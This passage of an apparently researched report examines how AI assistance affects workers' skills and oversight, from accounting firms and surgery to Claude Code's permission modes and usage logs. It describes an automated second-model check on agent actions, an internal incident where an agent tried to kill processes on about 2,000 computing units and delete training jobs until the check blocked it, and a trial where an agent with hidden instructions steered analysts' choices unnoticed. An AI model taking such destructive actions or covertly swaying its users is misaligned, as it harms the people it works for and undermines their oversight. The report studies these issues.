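Other short experiments found similar results. In a reading experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people who had just used AI solved 76 per cent of the final problems without it, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 89 per cent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that, across that set of experiments, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. As in the engineers' trial, people chose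 what to ask for, so this pattern does not prove that hints are safer.

People may not notice that they have learned little. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with AI finished with an average of 27.3 of a game's 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for players without it. The players who had used AI had no reliable advantage in later rounds without it, but they still rated their own success more highly. Staff could similarly overstate how much they have learned if their company asks whether AI is teaching them.

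### Help that people kept

Some people do seem to learn from AI at work. In the study of customer support staff mentioned earlier, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, AI helped the least experienced workers most. As Tsipursky describes it, an AI assistant suggested replies during live conversations, and staff who had it resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. When the assistant stopped working, staff who had used it kept some of their gains. The less experienced workers had also begun to communicate more like the best ones.

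Outages make a useful test because workers don't choose when they happen. The results suggest that the staff had learned ways of handling problems and were not just copying text. But the study covered only one kind of work in one company, and what the assistant taught is hard to separate from what people learn anyway through months on the job. An outage is also a weaker test than randomly assigning people to work without the tool for a long time.

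Randomised experiments have found lasting gains too, although over much shorter periods. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the AI to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less educated participants did modestly better on follow-up questions after using AI, and more educated participants did no worse.

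The evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but this gain did not clearly last. Their detection rate was 31.9 per cent at the start and 36.3 per cent in the last phase, but three of the seven doctors, all of whom had started with below-average rates, did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase and so counted for less in the later rate. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (1.03 times as high, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). That figure doesn't account for changes in the patients, who were older in the last phase and more often had symptoms. The trial also had no group of similar doctors who trained without AI over the same period, so it can't show whether AI slowed or sped up the doctors' learning.

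*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with and without AI and found that those trained with it performed better in later colonoscopies. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could explain the result. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team suggests that its doctors may have learned from the AI and applied those lessons when it was off.

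### What could reconcile the results

Tsipursky suggests that feedback may explain why the support staff learned and the students with the unrestricted chatbot didn't. A worker who edits a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can try something different with the next one. A student who copies a solution may not discover the gap in their knowledge until the exam. The invoice clerks are closer to the students, because they wait a long time to hear of a fraud.

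The type of task may also matter. A suggested reply is an example of what a support worker has to produce, so reading good ones can teach the skill. The answer to an equation shows much less about how to solve it. In a colonoscopy, the AI's marker could teach the doctor what a missed growth looks like, but it may also make the doctor search less.

Effort probably matters too, since the engineers who had to fix their own errors learned more. But the guided tutor also made students think, and it did no better than ordinary practice. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that effort prevents harm than that AI which demands effort teaches better than existing methods.

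The results also depend on what the comparison group was doing. The students without AI were practising mathematics, which is a good way to learn it. If support workers get little coaching without AI, even mediocre instruction from AI could help them. AI might therefore help a company's untrained staff learn but do harm where it replaces a good apprenticeship.

These explanations are still hypotheses, because the studies differed in many ways at once. If they are right, moving from step 2 to step 3 of the invoice story could be especially harmful to learning. A clerk who clicks through 200 permission prompts misses the chance to learn from examining an invoice, forming a view and then reading why the AI disagrees.

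### What a decisive study would need

A convincing study would follow many workplaces for at least three years. A company with 40 offices could randomly choose 20 to adopt AI immediately and 20 to wait. Assigning whole offices would be better than assigning individual clerks, because clerks who sit together help each other. Both sets of offices would need veterans and newcomers. Veterans' results would show whether people lose skill faster with AI than without it, and newcomers' results would show whether they reach the level that earlier recruits reached. Within the offices that adopted AI, the company could also randomly choose which clerks get full answers and which get hints, to test whether the way people use AI affects their skill or only reflects existing differences between them.

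Everyone would take a supervised test without AI, using new cases and planted errors, at the start and every few months afterwards. To separate lapses of attention from lost skill, some tests should come on a day when the AI is unexpectedly off, and others after several weeks of work without it. People who did badly when the AI was unexpectedly off but well after several weeks without it would have needed only time to readjust. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. Such trials are better at detecting lapses of attention than lasting deskilling, because a doctor who lost skill while using AI would carry the loss into the period without it.

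The study would also need about 3,400 examinations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 28 to 25 per cent, and more once researchers allowed for differences between doctors. Researchers would have to keep testing people who changed jobs, since a team's average can stay steady even as individuals lose skill if its weakest members leave. They would also have to record every change to the AI, because a new version could alter how people work with it.

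Persuading companies to take part may be the hardest step. Half of the offices would have to work without AI for three years while competitors used it, and their disadvantage would grow as AI improved. The accountants Lenharo mentions had used their software for more than a decade before researchers found they had forgotten routine tasks, and by then it was too late to randomly assign anyone to work without it.

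## Case studies of workplaces that automated over years

Until someone runs such a trial, the best evidence about years of automation comes from case studies, in which researchers watched or interviewed people in a few workplaces. These studies can show how one event led to another, such as whether people stopped checking a system before or after they lost the skill to check it, but not how common the outcome is. Companies rarely let outsiders study their failures, and researchers tend to write up the striking ones, so there could be a handful of bad cases even if most companies had no trouble. But one case can disprove a general claim, such as that people keep their skills as long as the software explains what it does.

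### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

That claim fails for a Finnish accounting firm. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the firm, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) examined it in more depth. The firm had nearly 1,000 employees and kept accounts for other companies, including energy companies with many buildings and machines. Depreciation spreads the cost of such fixed assets over the years a company uses them.

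In Finland, the rules for a company's accounts differ from those for its taxes. A client that buys a machine for €100,000 might write off €10,000 in its accounts in the first year but deduct €25,000 for tax. Somebody has to record the €15,000 difference and carry it forward. If nobody does this for each asset every year, the books stop matching and the cause becomes hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

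The firm did much of this by hand until it bought specialised software. An accountant typed in an asset's price and the method of depreciation, and the software calculated the figures under both sets of rules, allocated the differences and filled in a copy of the tax office's form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The 2018 paper says the firm used the software for over a decade, but the fuller 2023 account says it was used from 2008 to 2015.

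Managers withdrew the software, although it had not failed, because they wanted one accounting system for the whole company. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountants asked for some, but they couldn't list what they needed because they no longer knew everything the old software had done. One of them recalled that the people planning the change had decided against a "luxury feature" that turned out to be the function for allocating the differences between accounts and tax.

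Nobody allocated the differences by hand either. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking why balance sheets didn't match. The accountants also struggled to calculate depreciation in a spreadsheet and to find the right figures for tax reports. When the head of the unit asked where certain numbers in a report came from, an accountant could only say that they came from the old software. The one colleague the firm had made responsible for keeping up with the rules had disliked the decision and left soon after.

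A client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker, who traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would have faced sanctions without them. The accountants were legally responsible for these reports but now depended on a supplier for the knowledge needed to produce them.

The accountants relearned the work slowly. They opened old client files in an offline copy of the software and worked backwards from its results to its method. They also studied the law, solved example cases in workshops and wrote instructions for future staff. Managers made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017 skills were clearly improving, and the firm began automating the more repetitive steps again. The team leader was deeply frustrated that the firm had withdrawn the software without an equivalent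 replacement, but thought that staff had become better at judging whether a number made sense.

This account is based on 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss. Nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after. The accountants also wanted the automation back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the work was without it. Two of the four had joined at about the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points, so the firm had failed to pass the skill on to them. But accountants and managers gave matching accounts of the missing entries and the consultants' rescue, and both events are hard to explain unless the firm had lost knowledge it once had.

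### How reliance and lost skill reinforce each other

To explain what happened, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues drew a model with four loops that all start from a complex, time-consuming task.

| Loop | Chain of effects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | People do the task attentively → their skill grows → the task gets easier | The burden falls slowly |
| Reliance | People hand the task to software → they have less to do | The burden falls at once |
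| Individual skill erosion | Reliance makes workers complacent → they pay less attention → skill fades → the task gets harder for them → they rely on the software more | The loss reinforces itself |
| Organisational skill erosion | Reliance improves the firm's results → managers become complacent → they stop enforcing training → workers pay less attention → skill fades → reliance grows | The loss reinforces itself |

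Learning and reliance both relieve the burden, but learning takes months of effort, so busy people choose reliance. The model divides attentive work into three parts, and the accountants let all three lapse. They lost awareness of the activity when they stopped following what the software did with their entries. They stopped maintaining their competence, and one recalled tuning out in training sessions because the software would handle new rules anyway. They also stopped checking the output before sending reports to the tax office, and one pasted the software's prepared answers into replies to officials.

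Managers required only one person to attend outside courses. They encouraged the others to go but never assessed what anyone knew. Contrary to what Braverman's theory would suggest, they had no plan to take knowledge away from the accountants, and the head of the unit was surprised to find that their knowledge was gone.

The interviews support some links in the model better than others. They provide good evidence that reliance led to complacency and complacency to lost skill. It is harder to tell whether lost skill then increased reliance, because the software did nearly all of the task from the start and the accountants didn't feel the work getting harder while it ran. The clearest sign that it did came after the software was withdrawn, when they pleaded for automation to return. Four practitioners at two other accounting firms found the model convincing, but that shows only that it is plausible.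 A stronger test would compare firms that used the same software but differed in whether they made everyone train and practise.

Checking less was partly sensible, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, because the software produced accurate reports for years and freed staff for other work. If the firm had kept the software and it had continued to work, the lost skill might never have mattered. The firm's worst mistake was arguably removing the software without first finding out what its staff could do without it.

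### Why nobody noticed, and whether a visible record would have helped

Before the software arrived, the tax office regularly sent the accountants queries, many of them about errors or unclear items. These queries almost stopped once the software was producing the reports. Auditors had no complaints, and the firm got more done with the same staff. Everything that managers could easily observe was improving. The accountants' loss of skill stayed hidden because they made no mistakes in work they no longer did, and it only showed when people needed the skill again.

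The accountants could have inspected the software's work but rarely did. They could press a key to see the logic behind a step, check a spreadsheet that showed how the software had calculated a figure, or consult a clear manual that was updated as the law changed. The team leader said afterwards that they should have used the explanations more. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations may even have encouraged reliance, because the accountants felt that they could always look something up. Being able to inspect the work did little to preserve the accountants' skill.

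However, the same materials became valuable after the software was gone, because the accountants relearned the job partly from the software's old files, spreadsheets and manual. A company that gives up a system should therefore make sure it can still read the system's records.

A list of the software's steps might also have prevented the worst error. If managers had compared such a list with the new system's functions in 2015, they would have seen that nothing would allocate the differences. Reading the list would have taken about an afternoon and served a clear purpose, unlike checking explanations every day for years while the software made no mistakes. The 2018 paper suggests that managers may have to require people to use explanations, but the firm never tried this.

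### A second firm that introduced AI in phases

*Transition to Human-AI Work*, a paper by Joona Ruissalo for the 2024 Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, follows a large Finnish accounting company as it introduced AI. Ruissalo also worked on the 2023 study. The work resembles that of the invoice team. The AI reads purchase invoices and proposes an account and a value added tax (VAT) rate for each. The 66 interviews took place during the change, from January 2020 to December 2021, so the paper relies less on memory than the study of the first firm.

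At first, accountants entered most invoices by hand and checked each one as they went. Data scientists built the AI mainly from what accountants told them and watched people work only briefly, a couple of times, so the AI followed the official procedure but missed much of what accountants did in practice.

In September 2020 the company released the AI for a limited group of clients. It often made errors, even in entries it marked as certain, so accountants had to check anything that might be wrong. The checking was tedious, but it made them think about why each entry belonged where it did, and they came to understand the work better. They also became better at explaining the work to the data scientists, who used their feedback to fix the faults.

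Full use began in March 2021, after the developers had corrected the serious errors. Accountants now examine an invoice individually only if the AI is unsure about it. Entries for the other invoices appear in a report at the end of the process, without the invoices beside them, and accountants go back to an invoice only if a figure looks unusual. An entry that is wrong but looks normal can easily go unnoticed.

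The accountants gained some discretion, because they can switch the AI off for any client or supplier where it performs badly. But they use the time it saves to process more invoices, not to do more interesting work. Their corrections also become training data for the AI, much as Raisch and Krakowski's theory describes. Some accountants wondered whether they had started to accept its suggestions without noticing. Newer staff often didn't realise that the AI was a separate system.

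Ruissalo warns that accountants could lose their detailed understanding of the figures. This is still a prediction, because the interviews ended nine months after full release and nobody tested the accountants' skills. Ruissalo may also have found the same pattern easier to see in the second firm after studying the first. Even so, people checked most closely while the AI was bad and less closely once it improved, as the economic models predict. A company that judges its human checkers during a pilot will probably overestimate how much they will check later.

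### Trainee surgeons whose hands were no longer needed

In both accounting firms, the people who did the task handed it to software, whereas trainee surgeons lost practice because their seniors got a new tool. In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon and the trainee both work with their hands inside the patient, and the trainee does more as they improve. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon controls all the instruments from a console, and so can do almost the whole operation alone.

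Beane (2020), in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, describes a trainee who would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour robotic procedure. The senior surgeon knows that the trainee needs practice but would be slower and make more mistakes. If she slips, he can tap a screen to take back control. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery.

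*Shadow Learning* (2018) combined two years of observation at five sites with interviews at 13 leading US teaching hospitals. Approved ways of learning worked well for open surgery but not for robotic surgery, and only a few trainees became competent with the robot. Yet all the trainees could legally operate with it when they finished their training (Medical Xpress, 2018), so many had formal authority over operations they had hardly practised.

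The few trainees who succeeded used methods that their profession discouraged. In the 2017 doctoral thesis *Operating in the shadows*, Beane calls these methods premature specialisation, abstract rehearsal and undersupervised struggle. They concentrated on robotic surgery early, when they were still supposed to be training more generally. Some made and annotated recordings of expert operations. Others sought out senior surgeons who were less skilled with the robot and so more willing to let them operate. These surgeons gave them practice but were less likely to notice poor technique, which could put patients at risk.

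A surgical robot of this kind doesn't make decisions, so the case is weak evidence about whether people can oversee an AI's judgement. But it does show how a workplace can stop training people without anyone choosing to. Trainees had learned because surgeons needed their help, and they lost that practice when surgeons stopped needing it. The comparison with open surgery makes it unlikely that the trainees were simply less able or less motivated. However, the curriculum also expected them to learn both methods without enough time for either, which may explain part of the problem.

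### Bank analysts who kept their place in the work

Junior analysts at an investment bank faced a similar loss, though some avoided it. Beane recounts Callen Anthony's study of the bank, which used algorithms to help value companies in mergers. The bank increasingly had juniors collect the software's raw reports and pass them to senior partners, who did the analysis. This saved the partners time, but juniors who worked this way no longer learned how to value a company.

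One group ignored the new arrangement, and its juniors and partners did the analysis together. The juniors learned to manage the whole valuation and prepared themselves for more senior roles. They also found that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes gave values for the same company that were billions of dollars apart. Working together was slower, though, and introduced mistakes that were hard to catch.

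This group used the same kind of software as its colleagues but divided the work differently, which suggests that the technology did not make the loss inevitable. However, the group may have had unusually keen analysts or patient partners, and a bank under more pressure might not have tolerated the delay.

### Radiologists who questioned the AI and radiologists who ignored it

Experts in the same hospital can respond to AI in very different ways. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. The researchers spent more than 500 hours there over ten months and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. In each department, radiologists formed their own judgement before looking at the AI's, which often differed from theirs and came with no explanation.

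| Department | Evidence the radiologist could examine | What happened when the AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Detailed scans in thin slices, viewable in many ways | Radiologists investigated and often changed their judgement |
| Breast cancer | X-ray images of each breast, sometimes with ultrasound | Radiologists usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them |
| Bone age in children | One X-ray of the hand and a book of standard images | Radiologists looked again but rarely changed their judgement |

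The lung radiologists zoomed in on each spot that the AI had marked, changed the contrast, followed the surrounding tissue from slice to slice and compared older scans. In one case the AI marked three spots that a radiologist had not flagged, and he accepted two and rejected one. These doctors gained a useful second opinion. They kept control of the diagnosis without seeing the AI's reasoning because they could inspect the patient's scan, which was better evidence of whether the AI was right. The accountants at the first firm, by contrast, had plenty of explanations but little habit of checking the result for themselves.

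Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between departments. The lung radiologists thought the AI detected things they tended to miss. The breast radiologists had less time, with over 100 patients a day and under three minutes for each. The bone-age radiologists had little further evidence to consult. When the AI gave an age of 11 years and 8 months, they couldn't see how it had reached such a precise figure, because their standard images were a year apart. All three reasons are plausible, but a study of three departments can't separate their effects. The radiologists' general attitudes to AI were similar, so hostility to the technology is not a good explanation.

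The researchers argue that when experts accept or ignore an AI's results without engaging with them, the arrangement is close to automation. This is true of blind acceptance, but a radiologist who ignores the AI still makes the decision, and loses only some time and perhaps a useful warning. It is also unclear whether the breast radiologists were wrong to dismiss the AI's marks, because the study had no long-term results for patients. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back about an area the AI had not marked, and a colleague who examined the new images judged it benign. The AI may have been right, but only later health records could confirm that.

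The lung department, which made the best use of AI, also showed the only hint of dependence. When a technical fault kept the AI's results from loading, one radiologist messaged and phoned a technician, waited, searched the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote her report without them. This may have been ordinary care, because the AI sometimes found things she had overlooked. It could also have been an early form of the dependence that may have affected the Polish colonoscopy doctors.

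## Usage records of how delegation to AI agents grows

Case studies cover a few workplaces in detail, while companies that run AI agents have logs of the instructions, approvals and interruptions of hundreds of thousands of people. The most extensive published records concern Claude Code, the programming agent from the experiment with dangerous commands. Its maker, Anthropic, produced nearly all of them and benefits when people hand more work to the agent. Outsiders can't check the logs, but Anthropic has also published results that reflect badly on AI assistance, such as the lower quiz scores of engineers who learned with it.

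### Stages of delegation within one product

Users of Claude Code choose how much the agent may do without asking. Most of the modes described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* roughly match steps in the invoice story.

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | Nearest step in the invoice story |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reads files and proposes a plan | 2 |
| Manual | Reads files, but asks before most edits and commands | 3 |
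| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands | 3 for other commands, 4 for edits |
| Auto | Everything, unless an automated check blocks it | 4 if somebody watches, 5 if nobody does |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | 5 |

Users can switch modes during a session, so one programmer may work at several of these steps in a single afternoon.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

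Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares AI agent users by number of sessions. At that time, everyone started in manual mode. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from a person's instruction until the agent stops.

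Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise and now direct their attention better. Users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action when asked to approve it. Once they stop approving each action, they watch the work and step in when it goes wrong.

The same numbers could also mean that people supervise less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without stepping in. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. About 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14 per cent because the person had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same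 reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in about 3 turns out of 100.

Averages across all users can't show whether the people who stopped approving are the ones who interrupt. Experienced people may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and some may have changed a default setting they disliked. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have approved more actions automatically from the beginning.

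Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions moved in the other direction, falling from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this fall as a good sign, and the rise in interruptions among customers as evidence of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, but if so, the number of interventions alone is a poor measure of the quality of oversight. A more useful figure would be the share of the agent's serious mistakes that somebody stops in time. Without it, the February data are decent evidence that at least some experienced users still supervise the agent, but weak evidence that they do it well.

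The agent also brings people back into the work by asking questions. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. These questions help only if the agent can detect its own uncertainty.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It estimates that people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work was finished, but 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction led to around ten actions.

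An AI model produced these percentages by reading each transcript, listing the meaningful decisions, sorting them into planning and execution, and crediting each one to the person or the agent. This method can cover far more sessions than people could read, but it has several weaknesses.

The percentages give every decision equal weight. Suppose an accountant asks for a program that withholds payment on duplicate invoices, which is a planning decision. The agent then decides to treat two invoices as duplicates if they have the same supplier and number, which looks like a detail of execution. But some suppliers restart their numbering every January, so the agent's choice causes them to be paid late. People could make most of the planning decisions and still leave many important decisions to the agent.

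It is also hard to tell whether the model credited the right party. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger model on most sessions, but two models can make the same mistake. Many sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably as a check.

The most serious weakness is that a transcript shows who stated a choice but not where the preference came from. In the February study, the agent's most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches. A person who replies "the second one" appears to have made the decision, although the agent chose the options and may have recommended one.

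Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) measured this kind of influence in a randomised trial. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. At several points they had to choose between two defensible methods, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, the researchers picked one option at random and gave the agent hidden instructions to favour it. The agent had to stay honest and give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

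The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. Analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time, because its preferences were random. If some decisions followed the agent and the rest were unaffected by it, about 72 per cent followed it, since 0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86. Only 15 per cent of the analysts' written reasons mentioned the agent, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, adds that about half of the analysts surveyed afterwards rated the final recommendation as more their own ideas than the AI's.

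Both options were reasonable, so the analysts had little reason to resist, and they might have been more stubborn with a real client. An agent without secret instructions might also push less. Even so, the trial suggests that the 70 per cent is closer to the share of planning decisions that people put into words than to a measure of independent judgement.

### Experts hand over more and succeed more often

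In the June study, the model also rated each person's expertise at the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules the program had to enforce.

An instruction from a novice set off about 5 actions and 600 words of output, and one from an expert about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Novices reached "verified success" in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and found at least one hard sign of it, such as a passed test. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to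 7 per cent for everyone else. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind, value, subject and date, so experts' choice of tasks probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

This is encouraging for staged automation because it suggests that people can hand over more work while directing it well. But the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts. If the agent keeps failing and the person can't say why, that person will look like a novice partly because the session went badly. Some of the association between expertise and success may therefore come from how they were measured.

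Intermediate users succeed almost as often as experts. If a company's experts slipped to an intermediate level after years of delegation, their success rate would therefore hardly change and would give little warning of the decline. The study rated people session by session over seven months and doesn't show whether anyone's expertise was growing or shrinking.

### How the default changed

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automated check in March as an optional preview. On 14 August the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had pinned a different default. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same plans a week later. By early December, new versions of Claude Code in the terminal and in a popular code editor started in auto mode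 by default on every plan.

In this mode, the agent reads files and edits the project it is working on without any check. A second AI model checks most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages. It receives the person's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent tries another way or asks the person. Permission prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the check blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones.

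Anthropic justified the change partly with the experiment in which 1,053 testers missed most dangerous commands, and partly with usage records. Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, but they rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. By June, about half of active terminal users had written standing permissions for commands, and most of these permissions were broad enough to allow practically anything.

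The figure for bypassed checks is much stronger evidence than a high approval rate, which proves little on its own. Nobody was approving actions in the sessions that bypassed checks, so the old default protected only people who left it on.

The contrast with plans suggests that people pay more attention when they see a whole proposal in ordinary language. But people may reject a plan because they want a different feature, which doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step. Those who ask for a plan have also chosen to stop and think. Felder and colleagues' interviews suggest that people can start clicking through plans without much thought.

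### Whether control moved or disappeared

The effect of switching to auto mode depends on what a person did before. Someone who had bypassed every check gains one, and someone who approved prompts without reading them swaps a weak check for a better one. Someone who read each command may be worse off, and Anthropic wrote in its March article that the change is "arguably a regression" for such people. They seem to be a minority, judging by the usage records, but the records aren't enough to determine how small a minority.

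Everyone who used the prompts loses the chance to refuse an action because they would prefer a different approach. The automated check only assesses whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Some of the 3 per cent of prompts that people refused probably concerned such preferences. A programmer who dislikes how the agent is restructuring a file must now interrupt it or change the result later, because edits inside the project don't go through the check.

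If people had shifted their control from individual prompts to plans, they would scrutinise plans at least as closely after the prompts were removed as before. The 39 per cent figure can't show whether they do, because Anthropic gave it a week before the change. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the agent now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Much of that increase must come from removing the prompts, which were themselves interruptions. So far, there is good evidence that Anthropic removed a step many people had stopped using, but little evidence that they now exercise the same control somewhere else.

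The effect on new users is the hardest to judge. The developer Vonk (2026) observes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. Users in the February study tended to approve each action at first and gradually moved to automatic approval, but new users can now start with automatic approval. The early months of approving commands may have served no purpose, or they may have taught people what the agent tends to get wrong. Nobody has compared users who started with manual approval with those who started with automatic approval. The change also makes automatic approval an unreliable measure of trust, since a rise after August may mean only that people kept the default.

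### What people should still review themselves

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business and its customers depend on. Its documentation suggests manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and says to bypass permissions only on isolated machines.

The customers in Vorwerck's article make similar exceptions. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto manually verifies each action the agent takes on live systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all of his own code but reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let the agent send messages or emails without approval. Anthropic chose these people for a promotional article, but their exceptions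 make sense because they cover actions that are hard to undo or affect other people.

People have to recognise such work before it starts, which is difficult. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent in a long session eventually tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 computing units and delete hundreds of processors' worth of unfinished training jobs, but the automated check stopped it. The person who started the session may have had no reason to think it needed close supervision. "Unfamiliar code" also describes most of what a beginner sees, yet beginners are the least likely to change the default.

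Requiring approval for specific actions would be safer than relying on someone to choose the right mode. Anthropic lets users and organisations write rules that make the agent ask before using a particular tool, and these rules apply in every mode. With such a rule, the invoice team could let the agent handle ordinary payments while a clerk still approved every change of bank account. The clerk would then get a few prompts a week instead of 200 a day, and would have a reasonable chance of reading them.

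### Longer tasks leave more to review

The length of the tasks that AI can complete is growing much faster than people's capacity to check them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, study this length for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. They measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it, and find the length at which AI succeeds half the time. On mostly software tasks, this was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would be ten times longer in a year.

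People were slower to use this capacity. From October 2025 to January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of Claude Code's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was steady across model releases. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. If so, delegation could keep growing for some time even without better models. But if an agent succeeds at a 27-hour task only half the time, somebody has to check whether each attempt worked.

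A person can't approve every action in a task of that length, and can't read everything the agent writes either. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for each hour an employee worked. The software engineer Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, sets out how long an employee would need to read one week of their agents' output:

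| Department | Hours of reading |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent 40 hours only reading would get through about 9 per cent of this text. Most of it probably doesn't need to be read, but someone has to decide what to skip. Wilmers and colleagues found employees building tools to monitor agents, and Hochstein describes staff who have one agent review another's output. This makes the task manageable, but people increasingly learn about the work from other AI systems as a result.

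A one-page plan can describe the main choices in an hour's work, but it leaves out far more of a 27-hour task, so more decisions get treated as mere execution. METR also found in its tests that models are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. In one test, models had to design new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is a reason to keep people in charge of open-ended choices, but the analysts in Anthropic's trial usually followed the agent on those too.

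### Records from other companies

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides the closest comparison, although it also concerns Claude Code. Jellyfish used records from its own customers and linked many of them to the code their sessions produced. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns lasted at least 94 minutes. People were active for 30 per cent of the time or less in 83 per cent of the longest turns, compared with 9 per cent of shorter ones.

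This result follows partly from how Jellyfish defines a turn, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people supervise long tasks less. Jellyfish counts a turn as the stretch between two human inputs, so a turn can only become long if nobody gives any input. Some long runs were also mostly waiting, including one of more than three hours that an automated testing process held up. The data also don't show whether a person interrupted to stop a mistake or to add helpful information. The study does show that long unattended runs appear in records that Anthropic didn't select.

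Other makers have also moved approval to software. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes a feature of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, that lets a separate reviewing agent make the final decision on borderline actions. But the journalist Zac Hall notes that OpenAI at one point withheld automatic approval from its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 as a precaution. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability, which implies that a company can give a more capable model less freedom, as OpenAI did.

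### What the logs leave out

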